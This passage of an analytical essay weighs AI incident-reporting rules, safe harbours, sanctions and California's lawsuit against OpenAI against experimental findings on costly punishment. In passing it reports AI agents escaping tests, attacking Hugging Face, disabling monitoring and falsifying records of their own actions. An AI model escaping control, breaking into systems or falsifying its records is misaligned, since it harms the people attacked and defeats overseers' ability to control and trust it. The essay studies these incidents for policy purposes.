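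The White House also has a voluntary agreement with six companies, the Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates, as CNA (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for internal controls. One aim of the controls is to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
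- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place.
- By the same date, the companies aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

The Accord's signatories include some companies that aren't in the Frontier Model Forum, including SpaceX, the parent of xAI. But its milestones concern each company's own controls and don't require signatories to tell each other about incidents. The White House statement mentioned no penalty for missing a date. An auditor or a board committee could still make a breach harder to hide, especially if outsiders see the auditor's findings.

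The Paris call for AI safety and security of November 2026 has wider geographical support but the same weakness. BetaKit counts six countries and ten companies among its signatories, while the French presidency named seven companies. The signatories have agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. BetaKit says it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

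### Repairing the reporting rules

GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026. Most of them correspond to something that went wrong earlier in the year:

| Recommendation | A case it bears on |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Escapes that happen to cause no harm seldom reach other developers |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The July attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests |
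| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood studied the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation and within agreed limits |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Some agents had falsified records of their own actions |
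| Try out safe harbours for early and candid reports | Companies fear that others will use their reports against them |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry | The investigators had no mandate to verify OpenAI's repairs |

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a company which meets certain conditions, such as reporting an incident promptly and fully, will face a reduced penalty or none. Hoefer explains that companies might want one because the facts other developers need from an incident report are also the facts a plaintiff or prosecutor needs to prove negligence. A good report covers what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short.

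The objection is that a company that can escape punishment by confessing has less reason to be careful. An example with invented numbers shows how much deterrence is at stake. A company can spend 3 on careful testing to cut its chance of an incident from 20% to 5%. If it reports an incident, it pays 100 in penalties. If it hides the incident, the authorities find out 30% of the time and impose the same penalty, so hiding costs 30 on average.

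| Rule | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | The company's choice | What careful testing saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | 100 | 30 | Hides the incident | 4.5 |
| Full protection for reports | 0 | 30 | Reports the incident | 0 |
| Penalty for reported incidents cut to 25 | 25 | 30 | Reports the incident | 3.75 |
| No safe harbour, but a penalty of 400 for hiding | 100 | 120 | Reports the incident | 15 |

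Full protection gets the incident reported but removes any financial reason to spend 3 on careful testing. Cutting the penalty from 100 to 25 also gets it reported, and careful testing still pays for itself. This loses very little deterrence, because the company would otherwise have hidden the incident and paid 30 on average rather than the full 100.

The heavier penalty for hiding works best in this example, but it requires a large fine and a fair chance of detection. If the authorities found only 5% of hidden incidents, hiding would cost an average of 20 even with the penalty of 400, and the company would go back to hiding them. At that detection rate, with the original penalty of 100, a safe harbour would have to cut the penalty for reported incidents below 5 to get the company to report, and careful testing would no longer be worth its cost. A safe harbour therefore works best alongside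 audits or other checks that are likely to uncover hidden incidents.

A rule that protects only companies that report before anyone else does might not have covered OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI came forward. If the protection extended to lawsuits by victims, an organisation that an AI agent had broken into would bear its own losses. Legislators could avoid this by barring the report as evidence but letting victims prove their case in other ways. GovAI proposes only a trial run, which seems sensible when nobody knows how many incidents companies are hiding.

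### The sanctions so far

These are the main penalties and pressures that developers met in 2026, together with what followed:

| Who acted | What they did | Reason | Known cost to the company | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, after a report by Amazon researchers | Barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models | Possible jailbreak | Anthropic suspended two models for all users | Access to the models, at least for a time |
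| Philadelphia police | Criticised Anthropic in public | Two months to detect and report a false tip | Bad publicity | No specific change known |
| The press | Reported Google's incident | Public interest | Bad publicity | Google confirmed the incident |
| Critics online | Attacked Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill | Limits on the power to halt AI training | Bad publicity | Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |
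| Rep. Casar | Questioned Anthropic by letter | Late detection of the break-ins | Time and publicity | Anthropic answered |
| Federal Trade Commission | Opened an inquiry into several developers | AI safety | Legal costs | No result yet |
| California's Attorney General | Subpoenaed and then sued OpenAI | Unsafe testing and misleading statements | Legal costs, with penalties sought | No ruling yet |
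| At least eight states | Sued OpenAI | Harm to ChatGPT's users | Legal costs | OpenAI points to protections for children |

Rivals mostly responded only with words. Anthropic publicly compared its own incidents favourably with OpenAI's, and Amazon's researchers reported a flaw to the government. No developer is publicly known to have refused to do business with another because of the July incidents. Antitrust law makes a joint refusal risky, but a company could have refused on its own.

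An AI developer's staff know more about it than any rival does. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that developers respond to pressure because they fear losing talented people, and that objections from staff, journalists and outside experts have achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. He wants more such pressure, but considers Anthropic's response to criticism of its draft bill inadequate. Anthropic said it would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches but, according to Wiblin, had not agreed to let them halt a model's training themselves.

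Employees who speak out also take a risk. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers. Wiblin writes that each described a different, weak reason for the dismissal, while OpenAI later referred to a larger breach of trust that it didn't specify. The Wall Street Journal linked the dismissals to an investigation of leaks. Whatever the true reason, colleagues may now be more cautious about speaking out.

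California's SB 53 protects only those employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, they may report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or somebody in the company with power to act. If the company punishes them and they show that their disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. These provisions don't protect an engineer who warns a counterpart at a rival developer. New York's act has no section on employees.

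Customers' reactions are harder to assess because people change suppliers for many reasons. In September, eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that more than a billion people used its products regularly, according to Saxena. There was no obvious mass departure of customers, though the figure doesn't rule out losses among the businesses that care most about security.

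A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. If so, the disclosure can't have prompted the inquiry.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The most serious legal response to the Hugging Face attack is a lawsuit that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November. State officials had said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, and the suit relies on much older law. Bonta alleges that unsafe testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community, and that OpenAI's practices and safety statements violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state also argues that the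 attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were escaping.

California's suit against OpenAI seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation proven at trial. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit names two OpenAI entities as defendants, and the company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each person a misleading statement reached, and a million people were reached, the total would be $5 billion.

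California's other demands may matter more. It wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works. Those changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53 provides only a fine of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. The general laws therefore let the state seek more remedies than the law it wrote for AI developers, but it has to prove its case under broad standards that courts have rarely, if ever, applied to escaped AI agents.

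Suing OpenAI may also cost California money, just as punishing others costs the punisher in a public goods game. The Los Angeles Times reports that venture capital for AI helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, and that half of this funding was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

It is too early to say whether the suit will change how OpenAI behaves. The company described its new network controls and monitoring in August, before the October subpoena and the November suit. It announced its agreements with four outside assessors on the day Bonta sued, so it must have negotiated them earlier. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the agreements to political pressure. OpenAI's own statement, as quoted there, says only that they support its commitments under the White House Accord. Fear of future lawsuits or laws may have influenced all these steps, but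 so may embarrassment over the attack.

The lawsuits over ChatGPT show that a state can act even if the company discloses nothing. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. By mid-November at least eight states had sued over harm to users, according to the Associated Press. Parents and users can see such harm and complain, but an agent may escape from a test without anyone outside the company seeing it.

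### Whether disclosure made punishment worse

Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies which volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Some later events fit this warning. Rep. Casar criticised Anthropic using dates from the company's own account. The Philadelphia police could criticise the delay only because Anthropic had told them about the false tip. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's admissions, including the 80 losses of control and the October report on disabled monitoring. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified.

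The comparison with other developers is less clear. Anthropic, Google and Meta had also confirmed incidents, and California's suit names none of them. But the attack on Hugging Face was larger than the incidents Anthropic disclosed, and Hugging Face had announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. It may also have supplied the figure of 80 in answer to the October subpoena rather than volunteering it. Bonta also accuses the company of a lack of transparency, so in his view he is punishing concealment as well as unsafe testing.

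Companies that disclose incidents cannot be compared directly with those that stay silent, because nobody can sanction a company for an incident that remains hidden. The known cases can also mislead. Suppose ten companies have similar incidents. Five disclose them, and the authorities punish two. The other five stay silent, and the authorities discover and punish one. Outsiders know of only six incidents. Two of the five companies that disclosed were punished, as was the only company caught hiding an incident, so disclosure looks safer. But a company deciding what to do faces a 40% chance of punishment if it discloses and a 20% chance if it stays silent.

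Developers with similar records in their files will probably watch how the court treats OpenAI's admissions. If the court counts each of the 80 cases as a separate violation and gives no credit for the reports OpenAI published, these developers' lawyers will have a strong argument for saying less. A reduced penalty for the cases OpenAI reported before the subpoena would give developers a reason to report their own cases early.

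## Whether the experimental results carry over to AI companies

In most of the experiments on punishment, volunteers received equal amounts of money, saw some or all of the others' contributions, and knew how many rounds they would play. AI developers differ greatly in size, can hide their failures, and choose whom they work with. They may also gain customers when a rival gets into trouble. Some of these differences probably make cooperation harder for companies, while others may make it easier.

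### Whether punishment works the same way outside the laboratory

In *Reciprocity* (2012), Guala distinguishes two readings of experiments in which people pay to fine free riders. On the narrow reading, the experiments measure motives and show that many people will give up money to punish free riders. On the wide reading, they also reproduce the mechanism that sustains cooperation in ordinary life. Guala accepts the narrow reading but finds hardly any field evidence for the wide one.

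Guala accepts that people punish one another outside the laboratory, but he argues that they usually lose very little by doing so. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded 171 episodes of punishment among the Bushmen of Botswana, and Guala judges that the punisher lost nothing material in almost all of them. He also retells the story of Cephu, a hunter among the Mbuti of central Congo, who hunt together with nets. Cephu secretly moved his net in front of the others' to catch the first fleeing animal. The other hunters ridiculed him, invited him to leave and took his meat. He gave in because his band of three or four families was too small to hunt alone. The group lost almost nothing by punishing him, since everyone joined in and they ate the meat they took.

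Guala suggests that volunteers pay for fines because they usually have no other way to show displeasure, and because anonymity and the rules of the game protect them from revenge. He notes that even in the laboratory, fines do little for cooperation if they cost the punisher more than a third of what the target loses. The fines in the token example are exactly at that limit, since they cost 2 tokens and take 6.

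Simon Gächter replied to Guala that effective punishment is hard to observe because people rarely need to use it. In the second half of one of his 50-round experiments with groups of three, players contributed 17.6 of their 20 tokens when they could punish and 6.4 when they couldn't, yet those who could punish used only about 5% of their opportunities. Herbert Gintis and Ernst Fehr made the same point about taxes, arguing that the average American never pays a penalty for evasion but nobody doubts that the threat matters. Casari (2012) cautioned in *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment* that field evidence is not straightforward to interpret.

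Guala answered that the rarity of costly punishment is hardly evidence for it. He accepts that anger at cheats is real, but thinks it helps mainly by leading people to support institutions that punish jointly and with little burden on the punishers.

Later field research partly supports both sides. In *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field*, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2014) found that some people punished offenders directly in real encounters, which counts against Guala, but less often when they could withhold help instead. Nikiforakis attributes this preference to the risk of retaliation, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment*. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues analysed 1,507 reports from 257 people and found that people chose between confrontation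 and gossip depending on the context.

Gächter expects few sanctions because there are few breaches. That explanation fits AI developers badly, because they disclosed many incidents in 2026 and their rivals still responded mostly with words. The comparison isn't exact, since developers had no clear duty to warn one another. Guala's examples suggest another reason for the lack of sanctions. The least burdensome way to punish Cephu was for everyone to act together, and competition law makes that risky for rival companies.

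### When a rival's loss is a gain

Players in the public goods game earn money for their own tokens, however many the others have. A company also cares about being ahead of its competitors. Suppose each player in the five-player example wants to maximise its lead over the average of the other four. A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 and gives 0.4 to each of the others, so it falls behind them by a full token. Withholding 20 tokens therefore improves a player's position by 20, instead of the 12 it gains when only its own tokens matter.

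A fine that costs the punisher 2 and the offender 6 sets the offender back by only 5.5 relative to the others' average, because the punisher's payment lowers that average by 0.5. Deterring an offender therefore takes four punishers who always act, instead of two.

But punishing also hurts the punisher less. The punisher loses 2, while the fine lowers the average of its four rivals by 1.5, so its position worsens by only 0.5. In a group of three, the same fine improves the punisher's position by 1, and with only two players it improves it by 4. Gaining from the fine removes the temptation to leave punishment to others, but it also gives a company a reason to punish close rivals whether or not they have done anything wrong.

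The problem is clearest if the punisher receives the whole fine, as a company might when customers leave a rival it has criticised. In this example, withholding represents careless testing, which saves a company 12 tokens. When the punisher receives none of the fine, each fine takes 6 tokens from the careless company and costs the punisher 2. If each of the four rivals fines the careless company half the time, it loses 12 tokens on average, just enough to deter it. If the punisher receives the 6 tokens instead, it makes a profit of 4 on each fine, and a company that cares only about profit fines everyone it can.

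| Punishers | Chance that each fines a careless company | Chance that each fines a careful company | Average loss if careless | Average loss if careful | Extra loss from being careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four seeks profit | 50% | 0% | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Two of the four seek profit | 75% | 50% | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| All four seek profit | 100% | 100% | 24 | 24 | 0 |

Punishment is twice as frequent in the last row as in the first, but it doesn't deter any company from being careless, because a company saves 12 by being careless and pays the same fines either way.

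Alam and Rai (2025) tested something similar with real people in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*. One player received $20 and could keep it or split it equally with a second player. A third player could then fine the first player $5 or $10. In some rounds, the third player received a 5-cent bonus for doing so. With the bonus, third players fined 72% of those who kept the money, up from 51%, but they also fined 23% of those who split it, up from 8%.

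If the same rates applied to 100 companies, 20 of them careless, punishers would fine about 10 careless and 6 careful companies without the bonus, and about 14 careless and 18 careful companies with it. The number of fines would double, and more than half would go to careful companies.

Selfish players were still more likely to be fined than fair ones, and the gap grew slightly, from 43 to 49 percentage points, so a player who considered only the expected fine had a little more reason to share. But players shared less as soon as they faced paid punishers, before anyone had fined them. In another experiment, they shared less often when a paid punisher was present than when there was no punisher. Alam and Rai conclude that payment makes people doubt the punisher's motives. When they programmed the game to punish every selfish choice and no fair one, players with paid punishers still shared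 less throughout the eight rounds.

*Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience* reports that when people know an enforcer can profit from a punishment, they no longer take it as a sign of wrongdoing, and it influences their behaviour much less. A developer that criticises a rival faces this problem even when the criticism is fair.

*Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment* found that a small bonus for punishing unfair offers nearly halved people's willingness to punish them, although large enough payments restored it. People also thought worse of punishers who accepted money. A company may be less reluctant to punish a rival, because the customers the rival loses could be worth a great deal and nobody has to hand over a visible bonus.

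Self-interest does not have to corrupt punishment either. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* explains punishment by bystanders as a way to defend their own interests. A developer that would suffer from an industry-wide accident has such an interest in stopping careless rivals, but not in harming careful ones.

Rules about what can be punished can also limit the harm from paying punishers. When Alam and Rai told players that punishers could fine only those who kept everything, payment did much less harm. Villages in the Italian region of Trentino used a similar arrangement for centuries. According to Guala, their charters defined the offences and let guards who protected the common pastures keep a third of each fine, while a local court settled disputes among villagers. AI developers could come closer to this arrangement if an independent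 evaluator or an authority had to confirm a failure before any sanction followed.

People may not see the need for such a rule. When Alam and Rai let the players who depended on the first player's generosity choose a version of the game, 42.5% chose a paid punisher, more than chose either an unpaid one or none. Because they preferred paid and severe punishers, these players earned about 20% less than they would have with no punisher.

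### Larger stakes and unequal companies

Volunteers in these games play for small sums. In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* (Reuben and Riedl, 2007), they earned an average of €13.76. Higher stakes alone needn't change the result, because multiplying the temptation and the fines by the same number leaves the deterrence condition unchanged. But for AI developers, the temptation can grow while the fines stay the same.

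Suppose a company valued at $500 billion is about to go public, and news of an incident would lower that value by 0.1%. Hiding the incident would protect $500 million, or 500 times California's maximum fine for failing to report. But a stock-market listing also gives the company a reason to disclose, because it must tell investors about material risks and they may sue if it hides one. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how likely the incident is to come out.

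People may also behave differently with money they have earned. Şule Güney and Ben Newell, in another reply to Guala, argue that experiments with earned money provide no evidence that costly punishment supports cooperation. A company spends revenue that its managers have to account for, so it is more like the players in those experiments than like players who receive free tokens.

Inequality between players has mixed effects on contributions. Reuben and Riedl put 81 people into groups of three for ten rounds. In some groups, every player got back 0.5 tokens for each token in the pot. In the others, one randomly chosen player got back 1.5, and so gained by contributing no matter what the others did. The unequal groups contributed more when there was no punishment, but lost this advantage when players could fine each other. The favoured players aimed their fines less consistently at free riders,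 and the other players raised their contributions less after a fine.

An AI developer with much more to lose than its rivals might be in the favoured player's position. In the earlier six-company example, a company that could warn only three rivals kept quiet because it would have gained 6 and lost 10 by disclosing. If an industry-wide accident would cost that company 2,000 instead of 200, it would gain 60 and would disclose without any threat of punishment. But Reuben and Riedl's result suggests that it would have trouble getting smaller companies to disclose too. They may consider its openness self-interested and see no reason to reciprocate.

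Smaller companies may also hesitate to challenge a leader. Another reply to Guala cites evidence that people are less willing to punish high-status individuals and groups.

### Hidden failures and known punishers

Players in the experiments usually learned at least the group's total contribution, but developers have no such total. A month without reports may mean that no incidents occurred or that several companies did not report theirs.

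People are also more reluctant to punish an offender they only suspect. Guala mentions experiments in which uncertainty made people less likely to reject unfair offers, and points out that free riders gain more when people give one another the benefit of the doubt. A developer that discloses an incident late may have hidden it or only just found it, and rivals usually can't tell which.

A company that punishes a rival is often easier to identify than a punisher in the laboratory. In most experiments, players learn how much others fined them but not who did it, whereas public criticism of a rival carries the critic's name. Kamei and Putterman, in *In Broad Daylight*, let players find out who had punished them and strike back. Over 15 rounds, this harmed cooperation in just one version of the game, where players learned only who had fined them, had a separate opportunity to retaliate, and couldn't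 see what had happened in earlier rounds.

Cooperation and earnings rose clearly in a version where everyone could see all the fines and the history, and could separately punish anyone for earlier fines. Players there retaliated less against those who had fined low contributors than against those who had fined high ones. An AI developer's private complaint to an authority resembles the harmful version if the rival learns of it but nobody else sees the evidence. If an evaluator published the evidence, others could judge whether the complaint was fair. But Kamei and Putterman warn that their result may not apply when a feud can continue while cooperation stops. This could happen among AI companies, which can stop sharing information for as long as a dispute lasts.

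Openness doesn't help if the group enforces a harmful rule. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) describes a game in which contributing cost both the contributor and the group money. Players contributed more when they could punish one another, which made the group poorer. If developers came to see publishing their failures as disloyal to the industry, peer pressure could enforce silence in the same way.

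### Companies that can leave, and people who can leave companies

Experimenters usually decide who can punish whom, and players can't leave, whereas companies choose whether to join a group like the Frontier Model Forum. That choice can help, and Guala cites experiments in which people tended to move towards groups with coordinated punishment. But companies may also join for the wrong reasons, as some members of Responsible Care may have done.

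The Trentino charters discouraged villagers from leaving. Villagers couldn't sell their rights to the common fields, and newcomers needed the approval of a large majority. Cephu gave in to his group because he couldn't hunt without it. A large AI developer, by contrast, can train and sell its models without belonging to any safety group.

Companies also differ from volunteers because many people take part in their decisions. According to Guala, Marco Casari and Luigi Luini found more cooperation when a fine needed the support of several players than when individuals decided alone, partly because the requirement reduced revenge and the punishment of contributors. A company's managers and lawyers might restrain one another similarly. But cooperation in the games also depends on players who punish out of anger even when they gain nothing by it, and a committee may be less likely to punish for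 that reason. Second-order free riding could therefore be more common among companies than among volunteers.

Organisations do sometimes accept a loss to show disapproval. In a reply to Guala, Gabrielle Adams and Elizabeth Mullen note that Vermont Law School gave up about $500,000 a year in federal funding by barring military recruiters over the army's policy on gay soldiers. An AI company's staff could push it towards a similar decision, or resign if it hid a serious incident, though Adams and Mullen also point out that employers often retaliate against whistle-blowers. None of these experiments had players whose own employees could object or leave, so they provide little evidence of how strong pressure from staff is.

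### A game with no known last round

Players usually know which round is the last, and cooperation often drops in that round, as it did even in Gächter's 50-round experiment. Companies don't know when their competition will end, which should help cooperation if they expect the competition to last.

Repeated interaction may not sustain cooperation if companies expect one of them to gain a decisive lead. In the two-player game described earlier, cooperation lasts if the extra gain from cheating once, *g*, is at most *δ*/(1 − *δ*), where a year of cooperation is worth 1 point and *δ* is the present value of a point earned next year. Suppose a company values next year's earnings at 90% of this year's and sees a 10% chance that the race will be over by then. Its *δ* is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it keeps cooperating if *g* is at most about 4.3. If it sees a 50% chance that the race will be over, *δ*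 falls to 0.45 and the limit on *g* falls to about 0.8. Safety agreements would therefore be most likely to break down when developers believed they were close to winning.

The table gives the likely effect of each difference, compared with the usual laboratory game:

| Difference from the usual game | Likely effect on cooperation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies care about rank | Weakens it, because contributing costs more and punishing innocent rivals can pay | Weak: follows from the calculation, but no direct test with companies |
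| Punishers have a suspect motive | Weakens it, unless somebody independent establishes the failure first | Good in the laboratory, as Alam and Rai found across several experiments, but untested among competitors |
| Stakes are much higher | Weakens it where penalties don't grow with the temptation | Weak: mostly reasoning |
| A few unequal companies | Mixed, since a leader may act alone but has trouble bringing others along | Moderate to weak: Reuben and Riedl tested 81 people |
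| Only the offender may know of a failure | Weakens it | Moderate: the incidents of 2026 and indirect experimental evidence |
| Targets know who punished them | Weakens it if only they know, may strengthen it if everyone sees the whole record | Moderate: Kamei and Putterman found both effects |
| Companies choose whether to join | Mixed, and weaker where leaving is cheap | Moderate: experiments and historical cases, but few involving companies |
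| Organisations decide, and staff can object or leave | Unclear | Weak: no experiment with comparable organisations |
| No known last round | Strengthens it if companies expect a long future, weakens it if they expect a decisive win | Good for the effect of a known end, weak for AI races |
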